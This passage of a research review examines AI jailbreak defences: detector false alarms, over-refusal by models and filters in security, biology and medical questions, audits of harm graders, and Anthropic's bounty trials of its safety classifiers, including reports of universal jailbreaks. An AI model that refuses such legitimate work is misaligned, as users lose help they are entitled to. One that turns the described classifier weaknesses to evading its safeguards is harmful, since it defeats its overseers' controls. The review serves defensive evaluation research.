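Setting a threshold on real traffic controls the average false alarm rate but does little to reduce false alarms for someone whose prompts regularly resemble attacks, such as a programmer who asks how to kill a process. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look malicious. They set each detector to allow about 5% false alarms on Dolly and measured its false alarm rate on OR-Bench. They also retrained seven detectors they compared with MTK, using OR-Bench prompts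 labelled as harmless.

| Detector | False alarms on OR-Bench | After retraining | GCG attacks caught | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| HSF | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| SaP | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
| MTK | 2% | not applicable | 95% | not applicable |

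SelfDefend, which asks a separate model (GPT-3.5 in this test) whether a prompt is harmful, had by far the most false alarms. HSF and SaP are both model-internal detectors, but HSF had the second most false alarms and SaP had very few. Access to a model's internals alone therefore doesn't determine how well a detector can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one with similar words.

Retraining reduced false alarms for every rival but usually made them miss more attacks. SaP had the worst trade-off, losing 32 points of detection to remove two points of false alarms. SelfDefend halved its false alarms without losing any detection, though they remained at 26%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rivals' problem is what they measure, not their training data. That is plausible for SaP and HSF, but SelfDefend's result suggests that its training data was at least part of the problem.

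MTK's 2% false-alarm rate may partly reflect its reference data. The study states that MTK's reference data and test prompts come from different datasets, but 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts come from OR-Bench, as do the pseudo-malicious test prompts. Even if no prompt appeared in both, MTK had examples of the benchmark's style and the original versions of its rivals did not. In the fairer comparison with retrained rivals, SmoothLLM matches MTK's 2% and SaP has a lower rate, but both catch fewer attacks than MTK. MTK still has an advantage, though a smaller one, and it is unclear how it would handle pseudo-malicious prompts from another source.

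In Zhang and colleagues' test on models that accept images, some of MTK's reference examples again came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. MTK flagged 1.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts on one model and 7.3% on the other, while the other defences tested flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%.

The measured rate of false alarms can depend heavily on the benchmark. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models in August 2026. The models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest is now a fairly easy test, so a low false positive rate on it is weak evidence that a defence rarely flags harmless prompts. This applies to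 the 4.8% rate of a recent text-based guardrail described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

Jordan also counted prompts that a provider's separate classifier stopped. Only Anthropic's Opus 5 had a substantial number. Its classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless but sensitive prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, which is nearly three times the 6.2% that the model itself refused. The classifier was no more likely to stop harmful requests, blocking 16.3% of those in StrongREJECT. It may cover only certain kinds of harm, which the two sets contain in different proportions, and some of the prompts labelled harmless may be debatable.

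Results for a single guard can differ just as much between ordinary and deliberately difficult harmless prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores a guard by the share of harmful prompts it blocks minus the share of harmless ones. One text classifier scored 87 points with ordinary harmless prompts and 22 with difficult ones. If the harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, its false positive rate rose by 65 points. Another classifier's score fell only from 80 to 71.

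*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and finds a similarly wide spread. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much, while PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts and missed 9.6% of harmful ones. Those rates are respectable on a hard benchmark, but they would be too high for blocking prompts on a service whose ordinary prompts were equally hard.

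Only a few studies compare internal and external detectors on the same test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no added defence refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. Adding either an external guard model or a probe on the middle layers left 26% unanswered. With a system prompt that encouraged caution instead, the model refused 39%. A sample of 100 is too small to show that the guard and the probe have equal false-alarm rates, but the result gives no sign that the probe causes fewer false alarms.

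Probes can do much better on other material. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports almost no false alarms from a linear probe on seven standard benchmarks, which include school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Such questions rarely mention anything dangerous. Most users' prompts are more like these than like OR-Bench, so the false alarms are likely to fall on a minority whose ordinary work involves dangerous subjects.

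### Subjects and users that get blocked

False alarms are an obvious risk in computer security, because defenders have to discuss the attacks they are trying to stop. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students sent while defending live systems in a US collegiate competition. The three models tested, including GPT-4o, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting vague and evasive replies as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, and zero for reading logs. These models are now old, and their refusals came from training, not from a separate detector.

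The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for prompts without them. The words are probably not the whole reason, because when Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from such words and claims of authorisation, they did little better than chance (AUROC 0.572). Predictions from a numerical representation of the whole prompt were more accurate (0.827). The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests, which would be harder to correct than a list of forbidden words.

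The models refused 21.8% of students' prompts that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing these statements lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks to 13.7%, although some refusals might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The higher refusal rate is understandable, since an attacker can claim authorisation just as easily. A detector that reads only the conversation cannot check such a claim, so distinguishing defenders from attackers may require verified accounts more than better classification.

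In biology, filters separate from the model cause most refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

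Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The test's design partly explains this, because the routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided such words and hid the danger in attached data. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that developers may reasonably set different limits. Across the combinations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. The stricter systems were mostly stricter about both, with little sign that they were better at recognising danger.

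Medical questions can also set off false alarms. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested an Anthropic model released in June 2026. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of US medical licensing exams, and 20.0% in PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of either set. These three models all correctly answered most of the MedQA questions that the new model refused or missed, so difficulty was not the reason.

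The refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. On MedQA, 92.3% of them concerned basic science, which made up only 45.1% of the questions the model answered. On RareBench, where the model suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It refused most often on inherited metabolic diseases in children, and somewhat less often on autoimmune diseases in adults. When the request was reworded in neutral terms, the model answered only 9.3% of the cases it had refused.

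On RareBench, every refusal was a block with no text, which suggests a separate safeguard more than a decision by the model. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they ruled out several explanations, including the length of the symptom list and mentions of death. They also found one diagnosis that the system answered twice and refused once. A doctor using the system would have had no obvious way to predict or avoid a block.

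Other false alarms depend on how people write. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests image generators' filters on prompts in several English dialects. One text filter flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same kind of prompts in standard American English. Adding a similar amount of misspelling did not reproduce the effect, so the filter was reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar text. The gap for Indian English was close to zero.

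Some of this bias probably comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study of offensive-language classifiers in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. When the researchers told human annotators a tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive. Any detector trained on human labels, including a probe on activations, could inherit this bias. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that safety filters also over-trigger in German and on content about marginalised groups.

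Some of the apparent bias against particular groups may come from the choice of test sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measures how often language models wrongly label statements about different groups as hate speech. One model did so for 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the test included such slurs for only some groups. When the same sentences were used for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. The model was less biased against mentions of Black people than it had appeared, but people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves would still be blocked.

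Some users who get blocked leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how many by using logs from 15 chatbots to compare what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and he found no clear effect for the remaining models. These figures cover justified refusals as well as false alarms, and they do not show whether users who left came back.

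## Audits of the classifiers that grade defences

Researchers can count false alarms with only a set of harmless prompts, but to count successful attacks they must judge whether each response is harmful. Experiments produce far more responses than people can read, so researchers usually leave this judgement to a grader, which is either a safety classifier or a general language model with grading instructions.

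Classifiers also label some of the data that defences learn from. Tehabsim and colleagues note that the harmless labels in WildChat come from an automatic process. If a classifier labels a disguised attack harmless, that attack can end up in the calibration data, where its high score raises the threshold and lets similar attacks through. A grader with the same blind spot will then mark the answers to those attacks as harmless, and the defence will look better than it is.

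### Agreement with people

HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, comes with a grader, a version of Llama 2 13B that HarmBench's developers trained to grade responses. Four studies have compared this grader with human labels: *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). The grader's accuracy depended heavily on which responses it graded.

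| Study | Responses graded | Accuracy of the HarmBench grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the set that its developers used to validate it | 90% |
| Mu | 400 responses to five known attacks | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Responses to plain harmful requests that another grader had already marked harmful | 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% for Gemma-27B |

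For the study in the last row, Schwinn and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four open models and kept only the responses that the grader StrongREJECT marked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and, by the paper's counts, found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that responses became rarer as the human ratings became more severe, which fits 22%.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other graders did little better than chance. The filtering had already removed most easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the "coin flip" in the paper's title describes how graders perform only on contested responses.

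The four graders also tended to fail on the same responses. One of them matched the human label only 17% of the time when the other three all disagreed with the label. Two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are guard models that developers also use as defences. A defence built on one of them and graded by the other could get credit even if it blocked only the responses that both recognise as harmful.

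Mu compared six graders, with a more encouraging result. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of responses and 95.2% of another that contained no refusals. A grader that gives a single overall verdict did much worse on the second set, where only 64.7% of the responses it marked harmful were harmful. Both graders used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the grading method. The designers of JADES also built the first set, but the designers of a rival grader built the second.

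StrongREJECT came second in Mu's comparison, though in a different version from the one that did badly above. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues used can produce 10,000 responses to a single request, nearly all of them harmless. Even if a grader rarely errs, most of the successes it reports will then be false, just as most of a detector's alarms on live traffic are false.

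Small general models can be much worse graders than the HarmBench grader. In Gao's set, people marked about 45% of the responses harmful. Based on Gao's figures for each grader's precision and the share of harmful responses it caught, the HarmBench grader would mark 53% harmful, and three small models would mark 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the instructions for these models, so better wording might have helped.

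### Same responses, different scores

The text given to a grader can affect the results as much as the choice of grader. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, regraded 397 saved responses to an attack that rewrites the harmful request. The HarmBench grader is given each response with a description of the behaviour to check for. It marked 83% to 94% of the responses harmful when this description was the attacker's rewritten prompt, depending on which model had helped to write the attack, but only 3% to 18% when it was the original request. Another grader, which was given only the response, marked 27% to 61% harmful. Hong and colleagues had no human labels, so nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth.

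In the same study, the choice of grader reversed the result for one defence. RPO, which adds optimised safety text to prompts, raised attack success by 3.2 percentage points according to the response-only grader and lowered it by 2.0 points according to a check for refusal phrases. The HarmBench grader showed no clear effect. GradSafe lowered attack success by 1.3 points according to the response-only grader. The confidence interval for this reduction excludes zero but accounts only for the choice of prompts, so a different grader might erase the gain.

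Rewording the grader's instructions can also have a large effect on its verdicts. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one model 12 versions of the same grading task. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changes in surface wording alone moved that share by up to 20.1 points. DeepSeek V3 still ranked as the least safe of six models under every version, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar scores, swapped places between versions.

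Much of this variation came from requests about copyright, for which the harmful share varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. It varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological threats and 3.5 for cybercrime. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, and small changes of wording seem to change the classifier's verdict.

### How grader errors move a success rate

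Let p be the true share of attacks that produce a harmful response, m the share of harmful responses that the grader misses, and f the share of harmless responses that it marks harmful. The reported attack success rate is

reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives realistic values for m and f. It checked its grader against 600 human-labelled responses from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found m = 23.6% and f = 2.3%. In biology, the grader missed 33% of harmful responses.

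Suppose 1,000 attacks on an undefended model produce 500 harmful responses. The grader correctly flags 382 of them and wrongly flags about 12 harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful responses is 39% when the true rate is 50%. Now suppose a defence cuts the harmful responses to ten. The grader flags about eight of them and about 23 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 3%, three times the true rate of 1%. At these error rates, the reported rate is too low when the true rate is above about 9% and too high when it is below that.

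The grader thus understates both the original danger and the benefit of the defence. The true attack success rate fell by 98%, but the reported rate fell by 92%. Even a perfect defence would have a reported rate of 2.3%.

A researcher who knows m and f can recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This removes the false successes but does not count the harmful responses that the grader missed. Precision also falls as harmful responses become rarer, from 97% without the defence to 25% with it in this example, so a precision measured in one experiment can be badly wrong for another.

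Neither correction works if the defence changes the grader's error rates. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the harmful ones were still harmful. The HarmBench grader missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories. It wrongly marked 22% of the harmless originals and 14% of the harmless stories as harmful. Half of the responses were harmful in both sets, yet the reported attack success rate would fall from 55% to 39%. A defence that only made a model write in this style would appear to prevent nearly a third of successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 did much better on the stories, so not all graders share this weakness.

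Researchers often count an attack as successful if the grader marks any one of its responses harmful, so repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless responses has a 90% chance of at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after they corrected for precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

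### Whether "harmful" can be defined

Better graders would reduce these errors, but a grade can only be wrong if there is a correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that for jailbreaks the correct answer is often unclear. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which is easy to check. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers let another language model decide what counts as harmful. Two teams with different graders may then be measuring different things, in which case their results won't show whose defence is better.

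Rando and colleagues point out that grading a defence with a classifier can become completely circular, because the defence could run the same classifier and block every response it marks harmful. That defence would get a perfect score however much harm the classifier missed. A defence whose filter resembles the grader has a smaller advantage of the same kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable.

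A written safety policy can have little effect on a grader's verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders altered safety policies, one of which treated any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new policies required changes to more than 15%. Removing the policy barely changed their accuracy. They followed the altered policies more than twice as well when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". This suggests that they were able to apply the new rules but kept using the definition of safety they had learned in training.

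One reply to Rando and colleagues is that evaluators don't need a general definition of harm. For each request, they can list what a useful answer would contain and score how much of it a response provides. The list can come from the same model's answer without safeguards, as in Anthropic's red-team trials. The score then measures how much useful detail the safeguards removed, a much narrower task than judging whether a response is harmful. Mu's results offer some support, since the two graders that agreed best with people both break the judgement into parts. But if the unguarded answer is wrong, a response can match it closely and still be useless to an attacker.

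People can also check the responses, and they agree fairly well on whether a model complied with a request. Two annotators in Gao's study gave the same label to 75 of 80 responses, and Schwinn and colleagues agreed with 95% of the labels they reviewed. Judging whether the instructions in a response would work is much harder, and Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle with this unless they are experts. Schwinn and colleagues deliberately didn't assess this, and counted a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail.

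Tehabsim and colleagues applied a stricter test to 40 responses that the HarmBench grader had marked harmful. Only three contained harm that someone could act on. They report this result in a single sentence, and 40 is a small sample. If it was representative, the true share of flagged responses containing such harm is probably below 20%. A high attack success rate may therefore mean that a model often breaks its rules, but not that it often gives attackers real help. Developers may reasonably care about both, but they need to know which one they are measuring.

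### Results that do not depend on the grader

Some of the strongest evidence against detectors doesn't depend on a grader. For example, HiddenDetect flagged far fewer prompts under adapted attacks, and a researcher can count flagged prompts without reading any responses. Researchers can measure false-positive rates the same way, as long as the harmless prompts are labelled correctly.

A claim of perfect robustness is also easy to refute, because one harmful response confirmed by a person is enough. Even if half of the outsiders' 47 successes against JBShield were grader errors, its designers' claim of 0% would still be badly wrong. RTV's 7% is less certain. The audits found that graders wrongly mark between 2% and 22% of harmless responses as harmful, so these errors alone could produce a figure of that size. The true rate could also be higher than 7% if graders missed successful attacks.

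Large differences between defences are fairly reliable if the same grader scores both and the responses are similar in style. Small gains, such as GradSafe's 1.3 points, are not reliable, and neither are comparisons between papers that use different graders. If a defence and its grader rely on the same classifier, even a large improvement needs a human check, because the grader is likely to miss the same harmful responses that the defence missed.

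## Red-team trials of external safety classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its external safety classifiers and published how often the attackers succeeded. These trials are probably the best evidence that a classifier can withstand determined people who know it is there, although the headline results are based on small counts.

### From a written policy to a threshold

To build an external safety classifier, developers write a policy that defines what is forbidden, gather examples labelled according to it, fine-tune a language model on those examples, and choose a threshold for the model's score.

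Meta's Llama Guard is an early external safety classifier. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote a policy with six categories of harm, including hate, criminal planning and self-harm. They took prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published, had a Llama model write responses, and asked Meta's red team to label both. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs. The classifier's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is the score.

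The policy is part of Llama Guard's input, so an operator can change it without retraining. To make the model follow whatever policy it receives, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and relabelled those examples "safe". Such training may not be enough, since Alloula and colleagues later found that graders mostly kept to the definition of safety they had learned in training.

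Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers follow the same four steps, but language models write most of the examples. The policy, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) calls a constitution, lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The developers add translations, paraphrases and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless prompts to reduce false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new data instead of labelling examples by hand.

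The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second has to work while the model is still writing, so Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict, from each partial response, whether the complete response would be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and t₁ … t_T are its tokens, the training loss is

L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), for k = 1 to T.

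BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system stops the response as soon as the predicted probability passes the threshold.

For a later version, Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They looked for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without raising the false-alarm rate by more than 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations or 5 points on OR-Bench.

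Developers have to set thresholds by experiment because a classifier's score is not a reliable probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between the probability of harm a classifier assigns to texts and the share of those texts that are harmful. On data from outside the training set, the gap was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 and 19.8 for the smallest ShieldGemma model. With gaps this large, a threshold that works on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

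### Gaps in the policy, the data and the view

Even a classifier that applies its policy perfectly will let through a dangerous request that fits none of the policy's forbidden categories. Inan and colleagues also say they cannot claim that their examples cover their own policy completely.

Llama Guard's data was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and all of it was in English. The classifier's area under the precision-recall curve for prompts was 0.945 on its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Some of that drop has other causes, since ToxicChat's labels follow a different definition of harm and far fewer of its prompts are harmful, which lowers precision. Llama Guard still did better on ToxicChat than the two commercial tools in the comparison, which scored 0.588 and 0.532.

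A safety classifier made from a language model can still generate harmful text, and its accuracy can depend on how its instructions are worded. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might produce unsafe text if someone used it as a chatbot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten such models and found two that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a label. The accuracy of one ShieldGemma model fell by 20.7 percentage points when a generic instruction replaced the one that worked best.

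The third gap comes from what the classifier receives. A prompt classifier doesn't receive the response, and a response classifier may pass text that looks harmless alone but is harmful as an answer to the prompt. Neither receives the user's other conversations, so neither can stop the mosaic prompting that Glukhov and colleagues described. Classifiers also don't protect traffic that bypasses them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

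### The 2025 trials

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws). They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by finding a single method that got the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had only text access, but Anthropic described the system's design to them and, after a first submission, told them which answers had passed. This made them adaptive attackers in the strict sense, with better feedback than a criminal would get.

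Anthropic estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Its headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious one based on the low end of that range. The estimate depends partly on self-reported hours.

A grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in similar detail to the unguarded model, and the best participant answered six that way across all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the higher-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

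One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report from the results, which is fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would have kept the answers.

They also replayed a random sample of prompts from the trial against different versions of the system. The model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. The prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts.

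Preventing universal jailbreaks matters most if an attacker needs help with many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, about the best participant's success rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a slightly more complex model of this kind, which they stress is only an illustration. The steps may well not be independent, because a method that works on one question often works on others.

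The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers for chemical weapons that used less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. On 5,000 real conversations, these raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased compute by 23.7% and cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's two best-known results therefore come from different systems. People had attacked only the prototype, so the result for the more practical system is based on automated tests alone.

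A public challenge followed within days. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

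Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because participants could check their answers with an automatic grader and because it did not update the classifiers during the week. Both points are reasonable, but participants had only a week, and attackers need to find a universal jailbreak only once.

### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the response in the context of that prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older pair.

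The next design arranged two classifiers in a cascade to save money. A small one reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one that makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead only to a second check.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model. Training such a probe to work during a response raises a difficulty. The label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful response may begin with many harmless tokens, and penalising the probe for scoring those as harmless would teach it the wrong lesson. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weight the penalty at each position t by

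wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s.

Here τ is a constant set to 1, not a detection threshold. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets a weight of 0.998 and the other two share the rest. Scoring the harmless opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so the formula penalizes false alarms heavily.

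On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. That nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Vassilev and colleagues had warned that detection models may fail together with the models they monitor, and these results are some evidence that mixing the two types of detector reduces shared errors. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they tested on, which inflates the results for the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

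In the final system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The paper reports that this takes roughly 1% extra compute. This suggests that white-box and text-based detectors can work together, since a provider has access to both and can use each where it is strongest.

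Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any truly harmful requests, so the false-positive rate could be somewhat lower.

The final system refused 0.05% of live traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older pair of classifiers refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own tests. Anthropic instead reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which overstates what the new design achieved. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions, so its main advantage over them was that it used less compute.

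### How much the vulnerability rates can show

Paid attackers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives their counts, with 95% intervals calculated assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

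| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals on live traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
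| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate falls from the first system to the last, but all four intervals overlap. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that exchange classifiers are substantially more robust. Suppose instead that the two systems were equally hard to break. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have had a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier, because that system received 24.5% of the queries. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

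Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 2,

which comes to 1.5% + 7.1% + 16.3%, or about 25%. A gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the first and last rows gives about 15%.

Participants found eight vulnerabilities in the three newer systems over a combined 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody planned the grouping in advance and the vulnerabilities are not independent, since one skilled participant can find several.

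The trials also used different models, with the older pair guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking guides, and paid more for universal jailbreaks but less for partial ones. The practice material probably made attacks easier to develop, and the lower pay for partial jailbreaks may have led participants to report fewer of them.

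The final system's most impressive result is that participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers had found four against the older pair, but over three and a half times as many queries. If the final system were no better than the older pair, there would be about a 37% chance that all four would fall among the older pair's queries, so the result is consistent with either no improvement or a large one.

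### Attackers outside the bounty

Results for the cascade without a probe depended on who attacked it. No bounty participant found a single method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty alone would have led Anthropic to overestimate that version's robustness.

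Government testers have had similar success. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broke every leading system it tested. Harmful biology answers took about five hours to obtain, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and for some models the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards rather than general progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

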